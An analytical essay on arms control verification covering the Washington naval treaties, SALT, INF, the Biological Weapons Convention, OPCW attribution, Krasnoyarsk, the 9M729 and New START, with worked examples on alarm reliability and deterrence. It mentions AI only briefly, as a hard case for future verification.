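Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors, the arms talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how large the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

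The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that any "large excess would be readily detected". This confidence was more justified for the number of ships than for their size, because spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage. Japan and Italy both built cruisers over the limit.

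Armies and air forces were harder to monitor from outside. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. British and French officials thought that the Allies' intrusive supervision of Germany after 1919 had been effective, but Germany had lost a war and had little choice but to accept it.

France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain resisted. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that some British stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level". The First Lord, the minister in charge of the navy, called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". No agreement on land or air forces followed.

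The British case doesn't quite match the model. Britain mainly worried that France would stop believing the British promise, made at Locarno in 1925, to defend it against Germany. It was less worried that French inspectors would help France to attack. The American case fits better, because the United States feared that Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

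### The freeze proposal and SALT I

As early as 1951, when the CIA studied a possible census of American and Soviet forces, it noted that freer inspection would leave Moscow less room to conceal weapons but put more American secrets at risk. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* traces this trade-off through two pairs of negotiations.

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately decided they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their production plants either, but saw no other way to check compliance. Eight years later, SALT I froze missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count launchers well enough.

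Vaynman and Volpe (2023) later offered another explanation in *Dual Use Deception*, arguing that military and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the space programme and the military used the same boosters and launch facilities. By 1971 the military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. Vaynman and Volpe think better satellites had little to do with the improvement.

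Both explanations fit the model, because either change raises the chance of detection without inspectors. Another weakness of the comparison is that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, so Moscow had a reason to refuse it whatever the inspections involved.

### Two rounds of INF talks

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and mobile, so satellites alone could not monitor a ban. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, failed. American officials nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit even a breakfast cereal factory. Soviet negotiators feared that inspectors would study permitted weapons as well as banned ones, and American officials came to share that concern about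 their own stealth technology and radar.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed continuous monitoring at only one production plant on each side. American laboratories developed a scanner to identify banned missiles at the gate without exposing the design of permitted ones. Both governments now thought inspections would do them little harm, and they signed the treaty in December 1987.

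The Soviet change of mind also depended a good deal on who made the decision. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, opposed inspections of conventional forces in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions. The political leaders outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspections had basically been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new assessment of the security risk, because inspections might embarrass the generals but would hardly alter the balance of power.

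### Domestic politics as a rival explanation

The same evidence could equally well support an older view, Nancy Gallagher's in *The Politics of Verification* (1999). She and other scholars accepted that fear of spying sometimes held up negotiations but considered domestic politics the more important obstacle. A treaty has to survive disputes among ministries, soldiers and legislators, some of whom will say no proposed monitoring is good enough.

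Coe and Vaynman reply that these disputes are so bitter only because monitoring is dangerous. American hawks and doves disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much harm it could do. If inspections had carried no risk, the government could have adopted whatever level of inspection satisfied the hawks.

This is a good answer to hawks who sincerely want a verifiable treaty, but not to people who oppose any treaty and complain about verification because that sounds more reasonable. Coe and Vaynman's own evidence suggests that such insincerity occurs. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe on its own territory, expecting to gain the moral high ground when Moscow refused.

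Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives domestic politics a larger role. She still thinks that monitoring can expose a state's weaknesses, but she argues that rivals are more likely to take that risk and reach an agreement when a new leader, a cabinet change or public unrest makes a state's intentions harder to predict. Her data contain about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

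This uncertainty may lead states that had trusted each other to hedge by putting an informal understanding in writing, with some light reporting. Enemies that had been sure the other side would cheat now see some chance that it won't, so they may risk an agreement if it comes with intrusive monitoring. Borland, for example, might go from 90 per cent sure that Arden would cheat to 60 per cent. It would still expect cheating, but would now think a well-monitored deal worth trying.

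Vaynman thinks doubts on both sides probably made the INF Treaty possible. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met with him and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal.

Her argument fills a gap in the earlier model, where each state knows exactly what the other stands to gain and can be unsure only about whether the other is arming. The trade-off can then limit how much monitoring states will accept, while political change affects when they look for a deal within that limit. The INF talks can't show which mattered more, because new leaders and new inspection methods arrived together. Political upheaval is also far more common than arms control, so it can be only part of the explanation.

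### Weapons that look like civilian goods

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and often civilian, so inspectors can visit them without learning much about the armed forces. Turning the material they produce into a bomb takes less space, and the work can pass for tests of ordinary explosives at any of many military bases. A ban on this step would need more intrusive inspections in more sensitive places.

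Vaynman and Volpe generalise this by asking two questions about a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which affects how many other secrets an inspector might learn. They applied both questions to 24 technologies, splitting some by period because the answers changed over time.

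| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft and tanks: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953: the "dead zone" |

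Nuclear inspections succeeded even though civilian and military plants are similar. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But the inspectors would learn little about the country's armed forces, and they could show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons had no such advantage, and the superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to reach a deal. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused, but could not prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of American space systems could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. Vaynman and Volpe expect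 AI to fall into the dead zone too.

The pattern is informative, but the researchers who found it judged both the technologies and the reasons for each outcome themselves. They do not claim that technology alone determines the outcome. Relations between the superpowers worsened badly in 1979, which would have made an anti-satellite treaty difficult even if spacecraft had been easy to tell apart.

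### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the one major agreement in the dead zone. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union could veto any action on a complaint to the Security Council. In 1979 anthrax broke out near a secret Soviet weapons facility at Sverdlovsk, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the offensive work there in 1992, but Russian negotiators later returned to the tainted meat explanation, as Ward (2004) recounts in *The BWC Protocol*.

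Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain biological facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) said that the draft would put military and commercial secrets at risk, and that declarations covering all work on defences against germ weapons would make the danger "truly unbearable". The talks collapsed that summer.

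Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, also made a separate argument that inspections would be ineffective. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If they were right, the trade-off was not the only obstacle. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that enough access will expose cheating, but in this case no amount of access would have been enough, even with every secret protected.

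Others disputed the decision. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, thought that completing the protocol, despite its flaws, would improve American security, according to the hearing record published with Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the rejection "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whom Coe and Vaynman cite, concluded that Washington gave up the chance to inspect Russian facilities mainly to protect its own biodefence programme.

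Ward argues that the protocol would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to restrict investigations of suspicious outbreaks and to define permitted quantities of germs, which could have given illegal work legal cover. Iran and other developing countries wanted to dismantle export controls. Any of them could block an agreement, because the talks required consensus. The American refusal ended the negotiations, but there is little reason to assume that they would otherwise have produced a strong inspection system.

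In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group whose topics include compliance and verification, but it ended its December 2025 session unable to adopt a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). On 7 December 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

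### Showing inspectors less

Governments have found several ways to limit what inspections reveal. Under managed access, the host lets inspectors in but controls what they see, for example by covering equipment or keeping them to an agreed route. Under New START, the host could cover individual warheads. Negotiators can also restrict where and when inspections happen. The Korean armistice confined inspectors to designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could visit.

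A cover can hide a violation as easily as a legitimate secret. New START's inspectors only had to count the objects under the covers, so the covers hardly hindered them. In a biological plant, though, the layout of the equipment or the size of the tanks may be commercially valuable. Mahley argued that firms would have to hide so much that rivals could cite the concealment as grounds for false accusations, which the firms could refute only by harming their business or national security.

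An information barrier is a device that measures something sensitive but reveals only the answer to an agreed question. The scanner at the Soviet missile plant came close to being one. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes, so the scanner examined the second stage through the closed canister. The Soviet side still complained later that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

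The host needs to know that such a device doesn't secretly record more than it should, and the inspectors need to know that the host hasn't rigged it. The device also helps only if a measurement can settle the inspectors' question. It can measure the size of a missile stage, but it can't measure what the owner of a fermentation tank intends to make, and the same tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

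A third party could in principle remove the trade-off by inspecting everything and telling Borland only whether Arden had complied. But Arden would have to trust that no inspector was passing information to its enemies, which Iraq had good reason to doubt in the 1990s. Borland would have to trust the inspectors to report any violation they found.

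## Who decides that a violation has occurred

Two sides that trust the same inspectors can still disagree about whether a violation has occurred, because someone has to judge whether the inspectors' measurements show one. That judgment requires an agreed reading of the treaty, a standard of proof, and a person or body with the authority to make it.

Interpretation can cause disputes even when everyone agrees on the facts. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned explosions that spread radioactive "debris" beyond the testing state's borders. The equally authentic Russian text used *osadki*, which is closer to "fallout". Ifft recalls that this slight difference led to disputes over whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. A later treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The seismic records of Soviet tests were clear enough, but converting them into yields was difficult, and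 some of the resulting accusations may have been unwarranted.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose Arden has 1,000 industrial sites and 20 of them, or 2 per cent, are violating a treaty. Borland's sensors raise an alarm at 95 per cent of the sites in violation and, by mistake, at 5 per cent of the others. They therefore flag 19 of the 20 guilty sites and 49 of the 980 innocent ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

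19 / (19 + 49) = 0.28.

In this example, a sensor that catches 95 per cent of violations is thus wrong in nearly three out of four alarms, because compliant sites far outnumber violating ones. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since only one of the 932 sites without one is in violation.

If a second check with the same error rates also detects a violation, the probability that one occurred rises from 28 to 88 per cent, provided that the two checks' errors are independent. A harmless chemical that set off one sensor would probably set off another of the same type.

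Governments seldom know what share of sites is in violation, so each starts from its own estimate, and two governments with the same measurements can still disagree. If Borland believes the share is 20 per cent, it should be 83 per cent sure of a violation after one alarm. A neutral state that believes the share is 2 per cent should be 28 per cent sure after the same alarm.

They may also differ over how sure they need to be. If a false accusation would do harm A, and overlooking a real violation would do harm B, Borland should accuse Arden when its confidence is higher than

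A / (A + B).

If overlooking a violation is nine times as bad as making a false accusation, Borland needs only a 10 per cent probability of a violation to justify an accusation, and a single alarm is enough. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, it needs 90 per cent, and even two alarms are not enough. Better sensors can improve Borland's estimate of the probability, but its ministers have to decide how bad each mistake would be.

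### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

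Science could not have chosen between three inspections and seven, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose seismologists could explain all but ten of a year's tremors, and one of those ten was a secret test. Inspecting three of the ten at random would give a 30 per cent chance of including the test, and inspecting seven would give a 70 per cent chance. In the repeated game described earlier, 30 per cent was more than enough to deter a patient rival, but deterring a less patient one required 67 per cent. The right number of inspections would therefore depend on how tempted Moscow was to cheat, which seismologists could not measure.

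The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of test-ban disputes to describe the argument over whether a state could muffle a nuclear test in an underground cavity. Opponents of a complete ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the evasion would be. Daley expects any limit on AI training to lead to a similar dispute over how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to catch.

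American officials in the 1970s asked whether verification was "adequate". The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, which sounded stricter, but both standards essentially required detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Podvig and Woolf record that in 1988 Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, told senators that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would get some sign of any militarily meaningful Soviet deployment.

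Under this test, a government can tolerate some uncertainty about small violations. In a report to Congress covering 2024, the State Department said that Russia "may have exceeded" New START's warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2025). The department could not be sure because Russia had stopped meeting its verification obligations, but it had high confidence that there had been no large-scale breach. It called the matter a serious compliance concern.

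Military significance is harder to apply in a treaty with many members, because a violation that threatens one state may not matter to another. Roberts (2001) noted in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's.

### Each government as its own judge

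The arrangements for reaching a finding differ mainly in who has to be convinced and who can prevent it.

| Who judges | What a finding requires | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One government | Evidence that satisfies its own officials | Its own diplomatic or domestic interests |
| Joint commission | Agreement between the parties | Either party |
| IAEA Board of Governors | A majority of the governments voting | Too few votes, or inspectors without access |
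| OPCW investigators, on the facts only | "Reasonable grounds" to believe | Lack of evidence, access or money |

The United States has the most formal national procedure. Every year the president must report to Congress on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. According to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), intelligence agencies supply most of the facts, and State Department officials compare them with the wording of each obligation. The director of national intelligence must concur, and the department consults the defence and energy secretaries and the country's top military officer.

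The report uses "violation" only when the government has determined that a state broke a binding obligation. When there is reason for suspicion but the facts or the law remain uncertain, it uses "compliance concern". For instance, the government found that the evidence did not show that Burma had violated the NPT in 2024, but it remained concerned about Burma's secrecy over past nuclear work. The distinction lets a government voice a suspicion without claiming to have proved it.

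Outsiders often cannot check what the State Department counts as a violation, because some of its findings appear only in secret annexes. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary on the 2020 edition, objected that the department assigned blame while offering little evidence. *Annual Compliance Report*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that the department was too quick to tolerate violations and had left out low-yield Chinese and Russian tests mentioned by a bipartisan commission. Neither critic could settle the matter from the published text. The United States also judges its own compliance, and found that it had complied with all its obligations in 2024.

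### Two parties in a closed room

Joint commissions such as SALT I's Standing Consultative Commission give the accused state a chance to explain itself before anyone makes a public charge. They meet in secret and can discuss classified information. Inspectors under such treaties may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", which makes their visits less confrontational and leaves the judgement to people with access to other evidence. Ifft considers the commissions generally effective and notes that START's commission issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements.

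Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, complained in 1985 that the Standing Consultative Commission had become a carpet under which diplomats swept Soviet violations. Such a commission has no judge, so a party can block a joint finding indefinitely by denying everything.

Both sides can cite a case from the 2000s. START prohibited Russia from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile and required any new type to be substantially different. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf think this would normally have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of extra warheads. But the United States apparently decided not to pursue it. The commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launchers distinctively and attach a red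 box to the front of its missile containers, so that inspectors could distinguish it from the Topol-M.

The red box kept a useful treaty working, and neither government was deceived. By contrast, the United States spent years objecting to the radar near Krasnoyarsk, whose military value was doubtful. But the red box also shows that a commission may reach the finding the parties want instead of the one the treaty text requires. That flexibility may be sensible between two parties, but third countries have little reason to treat such a finding as evidence of compliance.

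### Inspectors who report to a board

The IAEA separates fact-finding from judgement. Its inspectors report to the director general, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The Board decides whether a state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, and can refer the case to the Security Council. Small states benefit most from this arrangement. Ifft asks how a country like Bolivia could make an informed decision about technical work in Iran on its own.

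The IAEA Board can report a state for non-compliance without proving that it has diverted nuclear material. In 2003 it reported North Korea's non-compliance together with the agency's "inability to verify non-diversion". North Korea had expelled the inspectors a few weeks earlier, which could have protected it if the Board had needed proof of diversion. The rule puts the burden of proof on the state that controls access, which is sensible when only that state can produce the missing evidence.

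The governors are still diplomats voting on instructions from their capitals, and they have often been divided, as over Iran. A finding also does not oblige anyone else to act. Ifft wrote in 2005 that neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly had acted on the North Korean report.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons made from fungi in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and American officials said they had found the toxins in samples from the region. The Reagan administration made similar charges about Afghanistan. If the charges were true, Moscow was violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

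The convention had no inspectors to examine the claim. The United Nations sent experts to the region in 1982, but their results were ambiguous. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then argued that the yellow spots were wild honeybee droppings, because they were full of pollen. If so, the spots were poor evidence of an attack, since bees would leave them whether or not one had occurred.

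Washington stood by its finding but failed to persuade others. Roberts writes that many friendly governments concluded that America "could not be trusted to keep the evidence straight." He thinks the damage lasted, and cites later difficulties in convincing allies about Iran's weapons programmes and about a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998. America's 2002 judgement that Iraq had banned weapons did further harm.

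Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to join in punishing anyone. A stronger case would not have made all of them willing to act, but it would have made it harder for them to claim that they were holding back because they doubted the evidence.

### An international team that names the culprit

For several years, OPCW investigators could say whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. A joint team with the United Nations, which the Security Council created in 2015, blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and the Syrian state for a sarin attack in April 2017. Its mandate then lapsed after a Russian veto.

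In June 2018 Britain proposed that the OPCW take over the task. The members' conference decides such questions by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and no state has a veto. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions (McLeish, *Chemical weapons*). Opponents included Russia, China, India and Iran. Russia argued that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that attribution was part of that power. The decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), relied on the conference's authority to review compliance with the convention.

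The new Investigation and Identification Team can establish facts, but only the OPCW's member states can make a final finding of non-compliance. The team cannot compel anyone to give it evidence. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe. International commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which is lower than the one for a criminal conviction.

The team's fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published in January, concerns a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. Investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. They measured the remains of a gas cylinder, modelled its impact, and used chemical evidence to consider whether somebody had staged the scene. They concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had probably dropped the cylinder near a hospital, injuring 35 people they could name. Syria had not cooperated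 with the team before, but did so in this investigation after Bashar al-Assad had fled the country.

### Does a finding without penalties help?

Suppose sanctions on Arden will work only if ten states all join, and each will join only if it believes the charge. If each state relies on its own sources and has an independent 80 per cent chance of being convinced, all ten will be convinced only 11 per cent of the time. A single report that they all trust, with the same 80 per cent chance of being convincing, would convince all ten 80 per cent of the time. A neutral fact-finder can therefore make a joint response much more likely without any power to punish. But a mistaken report would mislead all ten at once.

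The Syrian case offers modest support. After the team's first report, the OPCW's Executive Council voted to condemn Syria's use of chemical weapons, as HSToday reported, and in April 2021 the conference of member states suspended Syria's voting rights. In response to the fifth report, the European Union issued a condemnation and a coalition of states issued a joint statement of support. Most of these governments already blamed Assad, and the reports did not persuade Russia. But they gave the coalition a common account of the evidence, which Washington had failed to provide in the yellow rain case.

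The findings came too late to stop the attacks. The report on the gas attack at Kafr Zeita appeared more than nine years later, and Syria gave investigators access because rebels had overthrown its government. Findings this slow can support trials and sanctions, but they would be useless against a breakout.

A fact-finding body must also be free to reach conclusions its strongest supporters dislike. According to Ifft, the United States has tended to welcome international bodies' work when it supported American conclusions and belittle it when it did not. He argues that a body credible enough to support an accusation will sometimes produce findings that help the accused. It then has to explain what its instruments could have missed. The CTBTO did so in its first statement on the Lop Nur charge, quoted in CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by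 giving its network's detection limit as roughly 500 tonnes. China cited the statement in its defence, although the statement could not rule out a smaller explosion.

Independence also takes money and physical security. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught Russian officers near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to break into its computer networks. That October the Executive Council rejected a budget that included money for the new team. The budget received 27 votes, one short of the required two-thirds of the council's 41 members. The full conference passed it a month later by 99 votes to 27, according to McLeish.

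A state that alleges a violation needs evidence it can share, but sharing is difficult when the evidence comes from spies. The United States showed some NATO allies its evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile but never released it to Russia or the public. Ifft suggests that governments use their intelligence to direct inspectors to suspicious places without revealing the source. The inspectors can then collect their own evidence, and other states can judge over time whose tips are reliable.

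Finally, no suspect or ally of a suspect should be able to stop the investigation. The OPCW team survived because its opponents could vote against it but not veto it, whereas a single Russian veto had ended its predecessor. The team sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN secretary-general, but if the case goes on to the Security Council, Russia can still veto any response.

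## What treaty partners did about violations

A government that cannot count on the Security Council has to respond to a violation itself. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a state considering a violation weighs what will happen if it is caught, as well as the chance of being caught. As Roberts quotes him, even very good inspections will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

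### Restoring the balance or going beyond it

Iklé described two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures bring back the balance that existed before the agreement, for example by building the weapons it banned. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if there had never been an agreement. He thought restorative measures alone would deter violations poorly, because a violator gains if it goes undetected and roughly breaks even if it is caught.

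Suppose two countries, Arden and Borland, have an arms treaty that is worth 1 point to Arden, and secret missiles would be worth 4 points to Arden if Borland never responded. If Borland only restores the old balance when it catches Arden, Arden ends up 1 point worse off than if it had complied, so Borland must catch it at least 80 per cent of the time to deter it. If Borland also arms enough to leave Arden another 3 points worse off, catching it 50 per cent of the time is enough. But if the treaty is worth nothing to Arden, restoring the balance deters it only when detection is certain.

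Iklé's phrase therefore fits some violators better than others. In the repeated game described earlier, a return to racing punished the violator because both sides preferred mutual restraint, but it hardly punishes a government that never wanted the treaty.

Punitive measures require what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", because the injured state must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. He expected political and economic sanctions to restrain cautious governments more than adventurous ones. He also thought that world opinion would soon forget a violation, and that the injured state might not respond, to protect other policies it cared about more.

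### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

The victors of the First World War imposed the Versailles Treaty on Germany in 1919. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft and submarines. Allied control commissions had the right to inspect any place in Germany as often as they wished. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study from a conservative American think tank, traces what the Allies did with the inspection results.

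The commissions were small, and German liaison officers obstructed them and usually gave the inspected sites advance warning. Even so, in December 1924 they reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers, had kept too much equipment and had not reorganised its police. The commissions missed some important work, including the tanks that the arms firm Krupp was designing under the name "tractors".

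Threats of military occupation worked for a while. In the summer of 1920 the Allies threatened to occupy German territory, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. An ultimatum threatening to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, also succeeded the next year. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany retaliated by blocking almost all inspections for most of the year.

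Britain and France also disagreed about enforcement. France feared another invasion and insisted on every clause, while Britain thought the terms harsh and worried more about communism and French dominance. After the Ruhr occupation, France felt unable to act without Britain. In October 1925 Britain, France and Germany signed the Locarno Pact, which seemed to settle Germany's western border. Allied troops left the northern Rhineland in January 1926, and the control commissions closed a year later with most of their complaints unresolved.

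In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the country's violations at length in parliament. The Allies had long known everything in the speech except Germany's secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union. They still closed the commissions the following month and left the matter to the League of Nations, which did nothing.

Adolf Hitler rearmed in secret for two years and then, in March 1935, renounced the Treaty of Versailles's limits and announced an army of 500,000. Britain and France objected, but in June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France was willing to fight only if Britain joined, and Britain said the matter belonged to the League of Nations.

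According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that military action in 1936 would have succeeded quickly, because the German force was weak. The Allies, especially France, greatly overestimated it. Hitler had made no secret of the violation, but better intelligence might still have helped by showing the Allies that they could stop him easily in 1936, before it took a world war to do so.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

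American intelligence found the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in July 1983, probably a year or more after construction began. It stood over 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, so it clearly broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty if it was for early warning. Former Soviet officials said that building at a legal site further north, at Norilsk, would have been very expensive because of the permafrost. They had expected Washington to notice the radar quickly and dismiss it as a technical breach.

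This is close to what Iklé had predicted. Moscow thought detection almost certain and went ahead because it expected little to follow.

The United States was slow to respond. President Reagan asked the Pentagon for options in June 1985, nearly two years after the radar's discovery, and announced his choice in May 1986. He sped up a cruise missile programme and stopped observing the limits of SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. But he also promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union. None of these steps dealt specifically with the radar. The Defense Department wanted to declare a material breach, which could have justified ending the ABM Treaty, but the State Department opposed this and Reagan never declared one.

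The United States refused every compromise over the Soviet radar. In October 1985 Soviet negotiators offered to stop work on it if the United States stopped upgrading its own radars in Greenland and Britain. Mikhail Gorbachev later offered to remove the equipment in return for a promise that neither side would leave the treaty. In September 1988 he proposed turning the site into an international space centre. Each time, the United States replied that the Soviet Union had to dismantle the radar.

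Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions in September 1989, and a month later his foreign minister admitted that it was a "clear violation" of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Demolition was slow, and in February 1993 the receiver building still had five of its 19 storeys.

Koch and colleagues credit American persistence first and Gorbachev's desire for better relations second, but the order is debatable. Gorbachev tried to keep the radar for more than four years, which suggests that he would not have given it up unasked. Yet Koch and colleagues also doubt that any earlier Soviet leader would have yielded. Washington could hold to its demand for six years at little risk because the radar was unfinished and a national missile defence would have needed much more than one radar.

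### Russia's 9M729 missile

The next major dispute, over the INF Treaty, also lasted about six years, but the treaty did not survive it. In 2013 the United States raised suspicions with Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile, and in July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia would not acknowledge that the missile existed.

In 2015 the Obama administration considered economic measures and several military responses, but it took none of them, at least in public. By early 2017 Russia had deployed the missile. That December, almost three and a half years after the accusation, the Trump administration imposed the first public penalties. It restricted trade with two Russian companies and announced research on a ground-launched missile of its own. It also planned a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships or submarines, which the treaty allowed.

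Russia now admitted that it had a missile called the 9M729 but said its range was 480 km, just under the 500 km at which the ban began. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and in February 2019 it gave notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August.

The United States withdrew only partly as a punishment. The Trump administration also wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned ranges. A threat to leave gives the other side little reason to comply if it believes that the government making the threat would prefer to leave anyway.

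In Iklé's terms, the United States then began to restore the balance. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended, but did not send a launcher for such missiles abroad until April 2024, when it sent one to the Philippines. Russia offered a moratorium on deploying its missiles, but NATO governments dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed them. Russia dropped the offer in August 2025. Two months later, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing 9M729 missiles at Ukraine, one of which flew more than 1,200 km.

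### New START without inspectors

The United States and Russia paused New START's inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and that November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. The United States did not need to investigate in this case, since its inspectors could not get in, and in January 2023 it declared Russia non-compliant.

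On 21 February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said that Russia would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. Isachenkov (2023) reported the next month in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that Moscow had stopped giving the United States information about its nuclear forces. Russia said it would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

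The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid. By June 2023 it had responded by withholding data and notifications from Russia and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia complied with the treaty. Russia did not, probably because it cared more about the war in Ukraine than about American missile data.

Russia and the United States kept at least roughly to the limits for several years after on-site inspections stopped. In the final exchange of figures, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. The breach that the State Department later suspected was small.

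Satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers. Each side also had stored warheads that it could load onto existing missiles, so neither could expect to keep a lead for long. This fits the earlier calculations, in which fairly poor monitoring was enough when both sides could retaliate.

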